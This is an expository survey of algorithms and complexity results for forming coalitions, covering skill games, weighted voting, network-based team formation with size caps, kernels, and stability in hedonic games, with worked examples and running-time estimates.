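In the independent set game, finding the best coalition structure is easier than computing the value of a coalition. The value of a large coalition is NP-hard to compute, but an agent alone is always worth 1 and no coalition is worth more than its number of members, so leaving every agent alone gives the highest possible total. Graph games become hard once negative weights are allowed, because the planner then has to separate agents who harm each other while keeping useful partners together.

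### Teams with the right skills

*Coalitional Skill Games* (Bachrach and Rosenschein, 2008) introduced a model in which each agent has some skills and each task requires some. A coalition can perform a task if, for every required skill, at least one member has it. The coalition's value depends only on which tasks it can perform. In one example, the agents are telecommunications companies, the tasks are clients to reach, and each company's transmitters cover some of the clients.

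Several questions about these games are easy. For instance, a program can test whether every coalition needs a certain agent to earn anything by removing that agent and checking whether the others can earn anything together. Measuring an agent's power is harder. Bachrach and Rosenschein prove that computing the Banzhaf index, a measure of power, is #P-complete even with one task, where #P is the class of problems that count the solutions of an NP problem.

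Agents with the same skills have the same type, so k skills give at most 2ᵏ types. Aziz and de Keijzer's algorithm therefore finds the best structure in polynomial time for any fixed number of skills. But five skills can give 31 useful types, and the running time would then grow as n⁶².

An ILP gives a stronger result, showing that the problem is FPT in the number of skills, k. This argument does not come from either paper. A team needs at most k members to cover its skills, one for each skill. Since there are at most 2ᵏ types of agent, the number of ways to combine up to k agents by type is bounded by a function of k alone. The program has one variable for each combination, which counts the teams of that kind to form, and one constraint for each type, which limits the agents used to the number available. Leftover agents can join any team, since extra skills never lower its value in this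 model.

With a single task that needs three skills, there are eight combinations in which every member is necessary:

- one agent with all three skills;
- an agent with two skills and one with only the third, in three ways;
- two agents with different pairs of skills, in three ways;
- three agents with one skill each.

With three skills, the ILP has eight unknowns, however many agents there are. It has 49 with four skills and 462 with five.

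The Banzhaf index and the Shapley value are also easy to compute when there are few skills. For each set X of skills, the program counts the coalitions of each size whose members have no skills outside X, which takes one binomial coefficient per size. Subtracting the coalitions that cover only part of X leaves those that cover exactly X. Coalitions with the same skills have the same value, so both can be computed from these counts. With ten skills and a thousand agents, the calculation takes about 59 million additions and subtractions of long numbers.

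### Winning coalitions and few weights

In a weighted voting game, the best coalition structure is the one with the most winning coalitions. Aziz and de Keijzer show that finding it is NP-hard by reducing from the problem of splitting numbers into k groups with equal totals. Each number becomes an agent's weight, and the quota is the total weight divided by k. There can be k winning coalitions only if the weight of each one equals the quota.

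A simple procedure always forms at least half the maximum number of winning coalitions. It first puts each agent who can win alone in a separate coalition, then adds the others one at a time to a coalition, starting a new one whenever the current one wins. Each coalition of several agents weighs less than twice the quota q, because it was still losing before its last member joined, and that member could not win alone. If the procedure forms c of these coalitions and leaves a losing remainder, all these agents together weigh less than (2c + 1)q, so they can form at most 2c winning coalitions. With a quota of 10 and weights 9, 9, 1 and 1, taken in that order, the procedure forms one winning coalition when two are possible. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than half unless P = NP, because deciding whether one or two winning coalitions are possible solves Partition.

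When there are only d different weights, Aziz and de Keijzer's table gives an XP algorithm. *A Constructive FPT Algorithm for Integer Cone Optimization with Convex Costs* (Jansen, Ohnesorge and Schumacher, September 2026) gives an FPT algorithm for the same problem, which it calls bin covering. For fixed d, the running time is polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the weights and the number of agents with each weight, so the algorithm could in principle handle billions of agents.

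Their method builds on *High-Multiplicity Bin Packing is FPT* (Koana and Kumabe, 2026), which solved a long-standing open problem with a proof that ChatGPT 6 Astra generated. Bin packing is the problem of deciding whether items of d sizes fit into a given number of bins. In coalition terms, the items are agents, their sizes are workloads, and the bins are teams with a limit on total workload. The obvious ILP has an unknown for every feasible profile, and there may be enormously many profiles. Koana and Kumabe instead group the profiles into classes by the remainders of their counts modulo d. For each class, their ILP has one unknown for the number of teams and one per type for the total number of agents of that type in those teams, which gives at most (d + 1)dᵈ unknowns.

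These totals are enough because the profiles in each class have the same remainders. The algorithm requires the average team in each class to lie in the region spanned by the class's feasible profiles. The totals for a class of m teams can then be split into whole-number pieces from which to build m − 1 feasible teams, and the leftover agents form another. For two workloads, the profiles (0, 2) and (2, 0) leave the same remainders, and their average (1, 1) is a possible team. Averaging (0, 1) and (1, 0), which leave different remainders, would require half an agent of each type.

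The method has 12 unknowns for two sizes, 108 for three and 1,280 for four, so it is mainly of theoretical interest. Jansen and colleagues reduce the running time to a doubly exponential function of d times a polynomial. For bin packing, they note that no algorithm can do substantially better unless every problem in NP can be solved in time 2 to the power Lᵋ for every ε > 0, where L is the input's length. This bound therefore relies on a weaker assumption than the exponential time hypothesis.

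Limiting the number of coalitions helps less than limiting the number of distinct weights. Koana and Kumabe cite a proof that bin packing is W[1]-hard in the number of bins even when all the numbers are small. Bin packing becomes a voting game if the items are treated as agents, the bin capacity is the quota, and agents of weight 1 are added until the total weight exactly fills the bins. Deciding whether k coalitions can all win is therefore W[1]-hard in k, even with small weights.

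### Finding the types

All these algorithms require knowing which agents are interchangeable, and finding this out can be harder than the problem they solve. Aziz and de Keijzer prove this for games that an algorithm can access only by querying the values of coalitions. In their example, coalitions of more than half the agents win, and all others lose except one hidden coalition of exactly half. The agents in the hidden coalition are one type and the rest are the other. An algorithm has to find that coalition to tell the types apart, which takes about 78 million queries on average for 30 agents and 6 × 10¹⁶ for 60.

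Even when coalition values have a short formula, testing whether two agents have the same type can be hard. Shrot and colleagues found a class of games in which this test is NP-hard, but computing a coalition's value in those games is also NP-hard. Aziz and de Keijzer show that the test is co-NP-complete for weighted voting games, where values are easy to compute. If two agents have whole-number weights w and w + 1, they have different types exactly when some group of the other agents weighs q − w − 1, because only the heavier agent can then bring the group up to the quota q. Deciding whether such a group exists is the Subset Sum problem.

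The test becomes easier if there are few types in total. In a voting game, sorting the agents by weight puts those of the same strategic type next to each other, so a program can try every way of cutting the sorted list into t pieces. A division is valid if, for every profile, the lightest and heaviest coalitions with that profile either both win or both lose. Checking every division takes fewer than 200 million comparisons for a hundred agents and three types, and polynomial time for any fixed number of types.

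This supports the approach of Shrot and colleagues, who start from a concise description of the game and work out the types from it. But not every concise description is suitable. A short program for computing values could encode the winning coalition of the earlier example as the only solution of a Boolean formula. Deciding whether the agents are of one type or two would then be intractable under standard assumptions.

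In *Concise Characteristic Function Representations in Coalitional Games Based on Agent Types*, Ueda, Kitaki and colleagues (2011) avoid the search by having the person who describes the game specify the types. They call two agents recognisably equivalent if this person knows they are interchangeable. The description then lists one value for each profile, which takes space of order nᵗ. Finding the best structure becomes a knapsack problem that takes about n²ᵗ steps.

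Later work also uses types when agents choose their own groups. *Hedonic Diversity Games* (2022) studies games in which agents have colours, such as professions, and care about the mix of colours in their group. It counts types separately from colours because two agents of the same profession may prefer different mixes. In one example with two types and two colours, the division of four agents into {a, c, d} and {b} is not Nash-stable because b would rather join the others. It is still individually stable, a weaker condition that lets a group's members refuse a newcomer.

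The person who states the types does not have to notice every equivalence. If a coordinator lists experienced and new drivers separately although they are equally useful, the algorithms take longer but still find the best division. Merging agents who are not interchangeable is riskier, because coalitions with the same profile may then have different values, and the division that looks best in the table may be poor.

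## Splitting a network into valuable teams of limited size

Grouping agents by type does not help when each agent has its own set of contacts. In a firm where everyone works well with a few particular colleagues, there may be no two employees who are interchangeable, even if the overall pattern of links is simple. A planner who wants the most valuable coalition structure can instead try to exploit the shape of the network.

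If the values have no special structure, a standard exact method is a dynamic program over sets of agents. For each set S, the program computes f(S), the highest total value that the agents in S can achieve among themselves. Working up from the smallest sets, it tries every non-empty coalition T within S and takes the largest value of v(T) + f(S \ T). Each agent is either in T, in S but not in T, or outside S, so for n agents the program considers about 3ⁿ pairs of sets. At a billion pairs a second, this takes about 3.5 seconds for twenty agents, more than two days for thirty, and nearly four centuries for forty.

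### Values that depend on links

Voice, Polukarov and Jennings (2012), in *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs*, place the agents on a graph and add a condition on the value function, which they call independence of disconnected members. If agents i and j have no link, i must add the same amount to a coalition S whether or not j is also a member:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}).

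The weighted graph games of the previous section satisfy this condition, because a coalition's value there is the total weight of the links between its members. The condition also allows a bonus for three agents who are all linked to each other. More generally, it holds exactly when the value is a sum of amounts for single agents, linked pairs and larger groups whose members are all linked to each other.

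Many natural value functions fail the condition. If every team needs a van that costs 10, only the first member adds that cost, so what i adds depends on whether j is already in the team, even if the two have never met. Voice and colleagues' own "coordination" function also fails, so their theorems do not cover it. This function gives a coalition a point whenever a member has one contact inside the coalition and another outside it. In the chain j–i–k, adding j to {i} raises the value from 0 to 1, but adding j to {i, k} lowers it from 1 to 0, although j and k have no link.

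When the condition holds, a disconnected coalition is worth the sum of its connected pieces, so the planner can ignore it. In a chain of twenty agents, this leaves one coalition structure for each choice of links to cut, reducing the number from 52 trillion to 524,288.

Voice and colleagues' main algorithm works through a tree decomposition from the leaves to the root, trying every way of dividing the agents in each bag among coalitions. For each division of the agents that a bag shares with the next one, it records the best total for the part of the network it has finished. It can discard everything else about that part, because the other agents there have no links to agents not yet processed and so do not affect the value those agents add. For a network of n agents and treewidth w, the running time is about wʷ · n, times a polynomial in w. A bag of eleven agents has 678,570 divisions, so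 a thousand agents with treewidth 10 require trying at most about 680 million divisions.

Without the condition, a sparse network does not guarantee an efficient algorithm. In a star with one manager and n − 1 subordinates, every coalition that includes the manager is connected. If one of these 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0, an algorithm that can only query values may have to query them all, even though the treewidth is 1.

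The problem is NP-complete for planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing links, even when the value is just a sum of link weights. The proof for planar graphs is long, but Voice, Polukarov and Jennings (2011), in *Graph Coalition Structure Generation*, give a short one for graphs in general. It starts from a Boolean formula with m clauses of three literals each:

1. Create one hub agent, and one agent for each of the 3m literals in the formula.
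2. Link the hub to every literal's agent with weight 1.
3. Link two literals' agents with weight −(3m + 1) if the literals are in the same clause or contradict each other, as x and "not x" do.

The positive weights sum to only 3m, so the best structure never puts two agents with a negative link in the same coalition. The hub can therefore join at most one literal from each clause. A total of m is possible exactly when one can choose a literal from every clause without contradiction, that is, when the formula is satisfiable.

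Planar graphs allow a somewhat better algorithm, because one can always split them into much smaller parts by removing relatively few vertices. Its running time is roughly n to the power 7.7√n, which beats 3ⁿ only above about 3,200 agents, where neither is practical. Voice and colleagues expected that no algorithm could do much better than an exponent of √n, since their reduction turns m clauses into a planar graph with on the order of m² vertices. This in effect assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) still rules out a running time of 2 to the power n^(1/2 − ε) for any constant ε > 0.

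When agents can divide their time among several teams, finding the best arrangement is NP-complete, even if each team has at most two members and each agent has at most three units of time. *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games* (Zick, Chalkiadakis and Elkind, 2012) gives an efficient algorithm for networks that are trees and extends many of its results to networks of bounded treewidth.

### A limit on team size

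Minibuses, offices and project budgets all limit how many people can be in a team. Such a limit violates the condition of Voice and colleagues, because whether agent i can take the last place in a team depends on whether agent j has taken it, even if the two are not linked.

Fioravantes, Gahlawat and Melissinos (2025) study this version of the planner's problem in *Exact Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Forming Coalitions of Constrained Maximum Size*. Each link has a positive whole-number weight, a team may have at most C members, and the planner wants the highest total weight of links within teams. Without the limit, the planner could put everyone in one team. A best division is also stable in the limited sense that no agent can gain by moving to a team with a free place, because any such gain would also raise the total.

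If C = 2, the task is to choose the most valuable set of disjoint pairs. In 1965, Jack Edmonds showed how to do this in polynomial time. If C = 3, the problem is NP-hard even if every link has weight 1. A team of three has at most three links, so n agents can reach a total of n only if they split entirely into triangles. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard even if no agent has more than four links. The problem therefore remains intractable even when both the cap and the number of links per agent are small.

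The same problem arises in epidemiology. In *Deleting edges to restrict the size of an epidemic*, Enright and Meeks (2015) ask how few trading links between cattle farms one must cut so that no connected group has more than h farms, which limits an outbreak that starts on one farm to at most h farms. Cutting the fewest links is the same as keeping the most links within groups, so h corresponds to the cap C. Their algorithm takes on the order of (wh)²ʷ · n steps for a network of n farms and treewidth w, and they note that similar methods can handle links with different costs.

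### Working through the network bag by bag

The algorithm of Fioravantes and colleagues also goes through a tree decomposition from the leaves to the root, but it has to keep track of team sizes. For each bag, it stores a collection of records. A record contains:

- which agents in the bag are in the same team;
- how many members each of these teams has so far, including any who are no longer in the bag;
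- the highest total weight that the finished part of the network can achieve with this division and these sizes, along with one arrangement that achieves it.

To keep the steps simple, the algorithm first adds bags to the decomposition so that each bag differs from the one before it by at most one agent. There are then four kinds of step:

- **Leaf.** The bag is empty, and the only record has a total of 0.
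- **Introduce.** An agent enters the bag. For each existing record, the algorithm tries the agent in every team with a free place and in a new team. It adds the weights of the agent's links to its teammates in the bag.
- **Forget.** An agent leaves the bag. If none of its teammates remain in the bag, the team is complete and the algorithm drops its size. Several records may now look the same, and the algorithm keeps the one with the highest total.
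- **Join.** Two branches of the tree meet at the same bag. The algorithm combines records that divide the bag in the same way. It adds the sizes from the two branches, subtracts the members it has counted twice, and rejects any team with more than C members. It then adds the totals and subtracts the weights of links between teammates in the bag, which both branches included.

Take the chain a–b–c–d with link weights 3, 4 and 3 and a cap of two members:

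| Step | Records and their totals |
|---|---|
| Introduce a | a alone: 0 |
| Introduce b | a and b together: 3; both alone: 0 |
| Forget a | b in a team of two: 3; b alone: 0 |
| Introduce c | b in a full team and c alone: 3; b and c together: 4; both alone: 0 |
| Forget b | c in a team of two: 4; c alone: 3 |
| Introduce d | c in a full team and d alone: 4; c and d together: 6; both alone: 3 |
| Forget c, then d | Best total: 6 |

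The best division is {a, b} and {c, d}, with a total of 6. Taking the heaviest link first would pair b with c and leave a and d alone, for a total of only 4. After b leaves the bag, the algorithm has to keep the record with a total of 3 as well as the one with 4, because only the first has room for d in c's team.

A chain needs no join steps, but suppose b has another contact, e, with a link of weight 2. The branches for a and e could then meet at the bag {b}. One branch has a record in which b is with a, totalling 3, and the other has a record in which b is with e, totalling 2. Combining them gives a team of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 members, which is over the cap. If the cap were three, the combined record would total 5.

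If the treewidth is w, a bag has at most w + 1 agents, who belong to at most w + 1 teams. Fioravantes and colleagues number these teams and allow any assignment of agents to numbers and any team sizes from 0 to C, so there are at most (w + 1)ʷ⁺¹ · (C + 1)ʷ⁺¹ records per bag. With treewidth 3 and a size cap of five, this bound is 4⁴ × 6⁴ = 331,776. Removing records that are impossible or that repeat another with the teams numbered differently leaves at most 1,335. A join must then check about 450,000 pairs of records. A thousand agents need fewer than a thousand joins, so the calculation should take seconds.

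The problem is therefore FPT when the parameter is the treewidth plus the cap. The following table shows how quickly the maximum number of records grows, after removing impossible and duplicate ones. The column without a cap gives the number of ways to divide the bag, which the algorithm of Voice and colleagues has to consider.

| Treewidth | No cap | Cap of five | Cap of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 1,335 | 15,970 |
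| 5 | 203 | 84,175 | 2.9 million |
| 10 | 678,570 | 7.1 billion | 2.9 trillion |

The algorithm also needs a tree decomposition. Finding one of minimum width is NP-hard but FPT in the width, and faster methods find decompositions that are nearly as good.

### When teams may be large

If the treewidth is fixed, the number of records is polynomial in C, so the problem is in XP for treewidth alone. It is probably not FPT, because Fioravantes and colleagues prove that it is W[1]-hard for treedepth, even without weights. A graph has treedepth at most k if one can delete all of it in k rounds, removing one vertex from every connected piece in each round. Small treedepth implies small treewidth, so the problem is also W[1]-hard for treewidth.

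The reduction uses the cap on team size to count edges. It starts from General Factors, a problem that gives each vertex of a graph a list of permitted numbers and asks whether one can delete edges so that the number left at every vertex is on its list. The reduction gives each vertex a block of agents with so many internal links that the best division never splits it. Each number on the vertex's list has its own smaller block, and one of these shares a team with the large block. If the team includes the block for the number α, it has exactly 2α free places.

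Each edge of the original graph becomes four extra agents. Either all four stay with the edge's own block, which represents deleting the edge, or they split into two pairs, one joining the team of each endpoint. The division can reach the target total only if these agents fill every free place, so α must equal the number of edges left at the vertex. The cap on team size in this construction is 100n³ for a graph with n vertices, so the proof does not apply to teams of five or ten.

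The problem is tractable for any cap on team size if the network has a small vertex cover number k. Suppose every link involves at least one of k managers, so that no two employees are linked directly. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the managers among teams. For each division, it fills the remaining places with employees, and placing an employee in a team adds the total weight of their links to its managers. This is a matching problem, solvable in polynomial time.

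For example, suppose that managers p and q have a link of weight 2 and that teams have at most two members. Employee x has links of weight 5 to p and 4 to q, and employee y has links of weight 5 to p and 1 to q. If the managers are together, the total is 2. If they are apart, the best matching puts y with p and x with q, for a total of 9. With ten managers, there are 115,975 ways to divide them among teams. If there are also a thousand employees and teams have at most ten members, a standard matching method needs about eight million steps for each division, and the whole search takes at most about fifteen minutes.

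Fioravantes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which they describe as showing that both algorithms are essentially optimal. It states that, under ETH, no algorithm runs in time (Ck) to the power o(k + C), times a polynomial in n. ETH has since been refuted, so the theorem is still correct as a conditional statement but no longer rules anything out. The reduction behind it is still useful, because it turns a formula with n variables and a similar number of clauses into a network where k and C are both at most about n / log n. Combined with SH instead of ETH, it rules out a running time of 2 to the power (k + C)¹⁻ᵋ, times a polynomial. Unlike the original bound, this leaves room for an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ rounds instead of trying every division of the managers. For ten managers, that would mean 1,024 rounds instead of 115,975 divisions.

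Two other parameters capture structure that helps when teams are large. The first is vertex integrity, which is small if removing a few agents leaves only small connected pieces. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the removed agents into teams. The pieces then fall into a limited number of types, and the algorithm solves an integer linear program to find how many pieces of each type to split in each possible way. This makes the problem FPT if all links have the same weight. If the weights differ, pieces of the same shape may all be of different types, and Fioravantes and colleagues leave that case open.

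The problem is W[1]-hard when parameterised by the second parameter, the twin-cover number. Suppose k project leaders are each linked to everyone except the other leaders, and the members of each department are linked to one another but not to other departments. If each team has B + 1 places and the departments have kB members altogether, the teams reach the highest conceivable total value only if every leader has B teammates and no department is split. Deciding whether this is possible is bin packing with k bins, which is W[1]-hard in k even when all the sizes are small.

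### Removing agents before the search

A network with a small vertex cover can have many agents who don't affect the result. If all links have weight 1, Fioravantes and colleagues can remove most of these agents, leaving a kernel with on the order of k²C agents, where k is the number of managers in the cover.

The procedure uses a maximum matching to give each of the k managers a reserve of up to (k + 1)C linked employees, with no employee in two reserves and the total number in reserves as large as possible. The planner can then delete every employee outside the reserves. Suppose such an employee, w, is linked to manager p and is in p's team. The reserve of p is full, since otherwise w could have joined it. At most kC employees can be in teams with managers, so at least C in p's reserve are not. Manager p can leave and form a new team with C − 1 of them, losing at most C − 1 links and gaining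 as many. Repeating this for any other managers in w's team shows that w is unnecessary. With ten managers and a cap of five, at most 560 agents remain, however many there were at first.

This argument fails with weights, because the links that p loses may be worth more than those it gains. Fioravantes and colleagues prove that the weighted problem has no kernel of size polynomial in k + C unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists think is unlikely. They reduce from Multicoloured Clique, encoding the number of each chosen vertex in binary with a pair of agents for each digit. The network then needs a vertex cover of only about the number of colours times the logarithm of the graph's size, so a polynomial kernel would compress the clique problem more than earlier results allow.

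A weaker reduction, derived here rather than in the paper, still works with weights. For each group of managers, it keeps the k(C − 1) employees with the highest total weight of links to that group. At most k(C − 1) employees can be in teams with managers, so if a best division places an employee who was not kept for a group with that group, at least one who was kept is free to take the place without lowering the total. For ten managers and a cap of five, at most 40,920 employees remain, so the method only helps in very large organisations.

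When cutting a few links is enough to split the network into suitable teams, the number of links to cut is a better parameter. *Edge Deletion to Restrict the Size of an Epidemic* (2021) gives a kernel with on the order of hq vertices, where h is the size limit and q is the number of links one may cut. A simple way to get such a kernel is to remove every connected component with at most h agents. After the cuts, each group in the rest of the network must contain an end of a cut link. There are at most 2q such ends and each group has at most h agents, so if more than 2hq agents remain, the answer is no. The same argument works for positive integer weights if q is the maximum total weight of the cut links.

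The remaining instance can be solved by branching, much as with Vertex Cover. Any connected group of h + 1 agents contains a tree of h links, at least one of which must be cut. The algorithm tries cutting each in turn, which gives at most h^q cases. With a size limit of h = 5 and q = 10 links to cut, there are at most 100 agents and about ten million cases. This method does not depend on treewidth, but it does not help in a closely knit network, where forming small teams means cutting most of the links.

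### How tree-like real networks are

Fioravantes and colleagues justify using treewidth as a parameter by stating that many real networks have bounded treewidth, citing *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data* (Maniu, Senellart and Jog, 2019). But "bounded" only means the treewidth stays below some constant, and with teams capped at five members, the algorithm needs a constant well below 10.

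Newer measurements suggest that it usually isn't, except in small networks. In *The Parameter Report*, Komusiewicz, Morawietz and colleagues (2025) collected 144 graphs from applications such as social network analysis, biology and route planning, and computed 21 parameters for each. All 21 values are exact for 59 of the graphs, and the others include heuristic values where necessary. The treewidth is almost always less than a third of the number of vertices, and often close to a tenth. The vertex cover number is often only slightly less than half the number of vertices.

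If team networks follow the same pattern, a network of sixty agents has a treewidth of about 6. With a cap of five agents per team, the dynamic program then stores at most 734,809 records per bag, whereas the general method would need more than 10²⁸ steps. For a hundred agents, with treewidth 10, the limit rises to the seven billion records shown in the table above. For a thousand agents, the treewidth would be around 100, which would make the algorithm useless.

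The method based on vertex cover does even worse on such networks. For sixty agents with a cover of 28, it would have to try about 6 × 10²¹ divisions. It does not depend on the cap, but this is useful only in an organisation where a few people take part in every link.

Some networks are much more tree-like than this. *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem* (2026) reports exact treewidths of at most 8 across 16 benchmark collections of graphs, which include molecules, proteins and fingerprints. One collection includes a graph with 417 vertices, but no graph in it has treewidth above 4. However, these graphs come from physical objects and mostly have fewer than a hundred vertices, so they provide little evidence about networks of who works well with whom.

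In social networks, by contrast, two contacts of the same person often know each other. A group of people who all know one another must fit into a single bag, so a group of fifty makes the treewidth at least 49. *Partitioning the Bags of a Tree Decomposition Into Cliques* (2023) describes some highly clustered networks whose computed decompositions have width above 100, although a measure that counts cliques instead of vertices gives them a width of 10. When team size is capped, treating each clique as a single unit could miss the best division, which may split a clique among several teams.

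Trading networks may be more suitable. Enright and Meeks report that the network of cattle trades in Scotland in 2009 had only about 1.15 links per farm, with repeated trades merged, and argue that many networks of this kind are likely to have small treewidth. Few links make this plausible but do not guarantee it, since a square grid of 900 farms has fewer than two links per farm but a treewidth of 30.

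Enright and Meeks implemented their algorithm and tested it on cattle-trading data. They expect it to be used mainly to judge plans made for other reasons, since an authority can check whether a different set of controls with the same cost would limit outbreaks to fewer farms. Fioravantes and colleagues report no experiments, so the performance of their algorithm on real team networks is unknown.

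Their lower bound also does not cover caps smaller than the treewidth, which are usual when teams have five members and the network is not very tree-like. They ask whether the running time in that case could be C to the power O(w), times a polynomial in n, without the extra factor that grows like wʷ. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a network with treewidth 10 and a cap of five would need about ten million records per bag instead of seven billion, and an ordinary computer could handle a hundred agents.

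## Stable groups when preferences form a sparse network

A planner who splits a network into teams assumes that people will stay in their assigned teams. In the chain a–b–c–d with link weights 3, 4 and 3, the most valuable division into pairs is {a, b} and {c, d}. But b and c each get 3 from this division and would get 4 from pairing with each other, so they have a reason to leave together.

Hedonic games describe this situation, because each agent in them ranks only the groups it could belong to.

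### Two kinds of stability

A division is Nash-stable if no agent would gain by moving to another group or by being alone. The group that the agent joins has no say. A division is core-stable if no set of agents could form a new group in which every one of them is strictly better off. Such a set is a blocking coalition, like {b, c} in the chain. (The weaker condition that nobody would rather be alone is trivial to satisfy by leaving everyone alone, unless the planner fixes the number of groups.)

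Some games have no Nash-stable division. Suppose Ann and Ben value each other at 2, Carl values Ben at 1, Ben values Carl at −3, and Ann and Carl are indifferent to each other. If Ann and Ben are together, Carl joins them. Ben's total is then 2 − 3 = −1, so he leaves to be alone. He also leaves if he is with only Carl, and if he is alone, Ann and Carl both want to join him. None of the five divisions is therefore Nash-stable. But {Ann, Ben} and {Carl} is core-stable, because a new group must benefit all its members, and Ben would be worse off in any group with Carl.

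The trouble comes from Carl's one-sided interest in Ben. If the two agents on every link value each other equally, the most valuable division is Nash-stable because, as with capped teams, any agent's gain from moving would raise the total. The algorithm of Voice and colleagues finds this division when the treewidth is small, even if some agents have thousands of contacts. In dense networks, finding any Nash-stable division is hard even with symmetric values. *Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited* (Hanaka and Lampis, 2022) cites a proof that the problem is PLS-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would also find local optima for a large class of other search problems.

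Core-stable divisions may not exist either. Suppose three students are choosing roommates. Ann would most like to share with Ben, Ben with Carl, and Carl with Ann. Each prefers either roommate to being alone, but none would accept a room of three. Whichever pair forms, one member would rather share with the student left over, and that student would agree to share.

Additive preferences cannot express this example, since someone who likes two people separately likes both together even more. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis (2024), in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*, use a game with six agents in which values are additive and symmetric. Agents a, b and c value each other at 3. Each of the other three agents, x, y and z, likes two of them:

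| Possible trio | Links to the third agent | What each member gets |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, x | a–x: 4, b–x: 5 | a: 7, b: 8, x: 9 |
| b, c, y | b–y: 4, c–y: 5 | b: 7, c: 8, y: 9 |
| c, a, z | c–z: 4, a–z: 5 | c: 7, a: 8, z: 9 |

Every other pair has a value of −16, enough to make both agents prefer being alone. Any two of the three trios share a member, so at most one can form. If {a, b, x} forms, a gets 7 but would get 8 with c and z, who each get at most 5 among the remaining agents. So a, c and z break away together, and the same happens with the other trios. If no trio forms, nobody gets more than 6, and all the members of any trio would be better off forming it.

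### Keeping track of temptation

A program that works through a tree decomposition can find the most valuable division by keeping only the best total for each way of dividing the agents in a bag. To find a stable division, it has to keep more information. Suppose Ann is in the current bag and gets 3 from her group so far, but a finished group elsewhere would give her 4. The division is unstable unless agents who appear later raise her value to at least 4. Another arrangement may have a lower total but no group that Ann would prefer to her own, so the program has to keep both.

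Hanaka and Lampis's algorithm records how much each agent in the bag values its own group, the group of every other agent in the bag, and the best group that has already left the bag. If four agents in a bag are all in different groups, the record contains 20 numbers. With each number between −100 and 100, there are up to 10⁴⁶ possible records, compared with 15 when only the total matters.

This algorithm also requires every group to be connected in the network. A group is therefore complete once none of its members remain in the bag, because any agent added later would not be connected to them. Without this requirement, agents from distant parts of the network could still join the group and change how attractive it is.

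### Why treewidth is not enough

Nash stability is NP-hard even when the network is a star, which has treewidth 1 and vertex cover number 1. Hanaka and Lampis prove this for additive preferences with small weights. They reduce from the problem of splitting 3n numbers into triples that each add up to T, where every number lies strictly between T/4 and T/2.

For example, take the numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 with T = 20. Each number becomes an agent, and there are two more "base" agents. The centre of the star is a stalker, whom all eight of these agents value at −1. The stalker values each base agent at 40 and each number agent at minus its number. Another agent, the helper, likes the stalker, and the stalker values the helper at 20.

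In a stable division the stalker must be with only the helper, since everyone else would leave. No other group may be worth more than 20 to the stalker. A group with one base agent therefore needs numbers that add up to at least 20, and a group with both would need 60. All the numbers add up to only 40, so the base agents must be in separate groups, each with numbers that add up to exactly 20. The groups {6, 6, 8} and {6, 7, 7} work, but {6, 6, 7} and {6, 7, 8} do not, because the group with {6, 6, 7} would be worth 21 to the stalker.

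The eight agents don't care about one another, so they accept any grouping among themselves, and the network doesn't limit how they combine. But if groups must be connected, each outer agent in the star is either in the centre's group or alone.

For connected groups, the algorithm of Hanaka and Lampis takes time (nW)^O(t²) for n agents, treewidth t and weights of at most W. This is polynomial for fixed treewidth if the weights are small. The algorithm is only XP, and the problem is W[1]-hard in the treewidth even if every weight is 1 or −1. With large weights, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with vertex cover number 2. The proof represents two bins by agents who each tolerate items up to a fixed total weight. The agents representing items each want to be with a bin, so a stable division exists exactly when the items fit.

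### Limiting the number of contacts

*Graphical Hedonic Games of Bounded Treewidth* (Peters, 2016) shows that many stability problems can be solved in linear time when both the treewidth and the number of contacts per agent are bounded. The second bound does not follow from the first, since a star has treewidth 1 but its centre can have many contacts. Preferences need not be additive, as long as each agent's ranking depends only on which of its contacts are in its group.

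Peters's proof uses logic instead of a separate algorithm for each problem. He defines a language that can refer to agents, groups, divisions and an agent's preference between two groups. In this language, the existence of a core-stable division is expressed as "there is a division such that, for every group, some member likes their current group at least as much." Nash stability and several kinds of fairness have similar formulas. Peters translates these formulas into monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of vertices and edges. Bruno Courcelle's 1990 theorem then gives a linear-time algorithm for any fixed formula on networks of bounded treewidth.

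The translation describes a division by the set of links that lie within groups. It describes each agent's preferences by recording, for every ordered pair of sets of contacts, whether the agent likes the first at least as much as the second. An agent with five contacts has 32 possible sets of companions, so this takes 1,024 comparisons. Peters suggests Dunbar's number, a proposed limit of between 100 and 250 on a person's stable relationships, as a natural bound on the number of contacts, but 100 contacts would require 2²⁰⁰ comparisons. Unless P = NP, the running time also grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the treewidth and the number of contacts increase. Peters treats the theorem as a proof that algorithms exist, not as a usable method.

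He also shows that the general result needs the limit on contacts. One of his proofs starts from the three students, adds an agent for each variable of a Boolean formula, and lets Ann be happiest with a set of variable agents that makes the formula true. If such a set exists, she stays with it and Ben and Carl share a room. If not, the three students keep switching partners and no grouping is stable. The network has treewidth 2, but Ann's preferences encode the whole formula.

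For Nash stability with additive preferences, Hanaka and Lampis give a direct algorithm. Its running time is dt to the power O(dt), times a polynomial in n and the number of digits in the weights, where d is the largest number of contacts, so the weights can be enormous. The algorithm uses the fact that a group can be split safely if its two parts are at least three links apart. No agent then has contacts in both parts, so neither part is more tempting than the whole group was. After all such splits, only a limited number of groups can be close to any one group, so about dt colours are enough to give different colours to any two groups at most two links apart.

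The program tries every colouring of the agents in a bag and their contacts. Once an agent and all its contacts have colours, the program can check whether the agent would prefer another colour. For a tree in which no agent has more than three contacts, six colours for six agents give 46,656 colourings per bag, or 203 after merging those that differ only in colour names. With treewidth 3 and four contacts each, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ colourings per bag, or 10.5 billion after merging.

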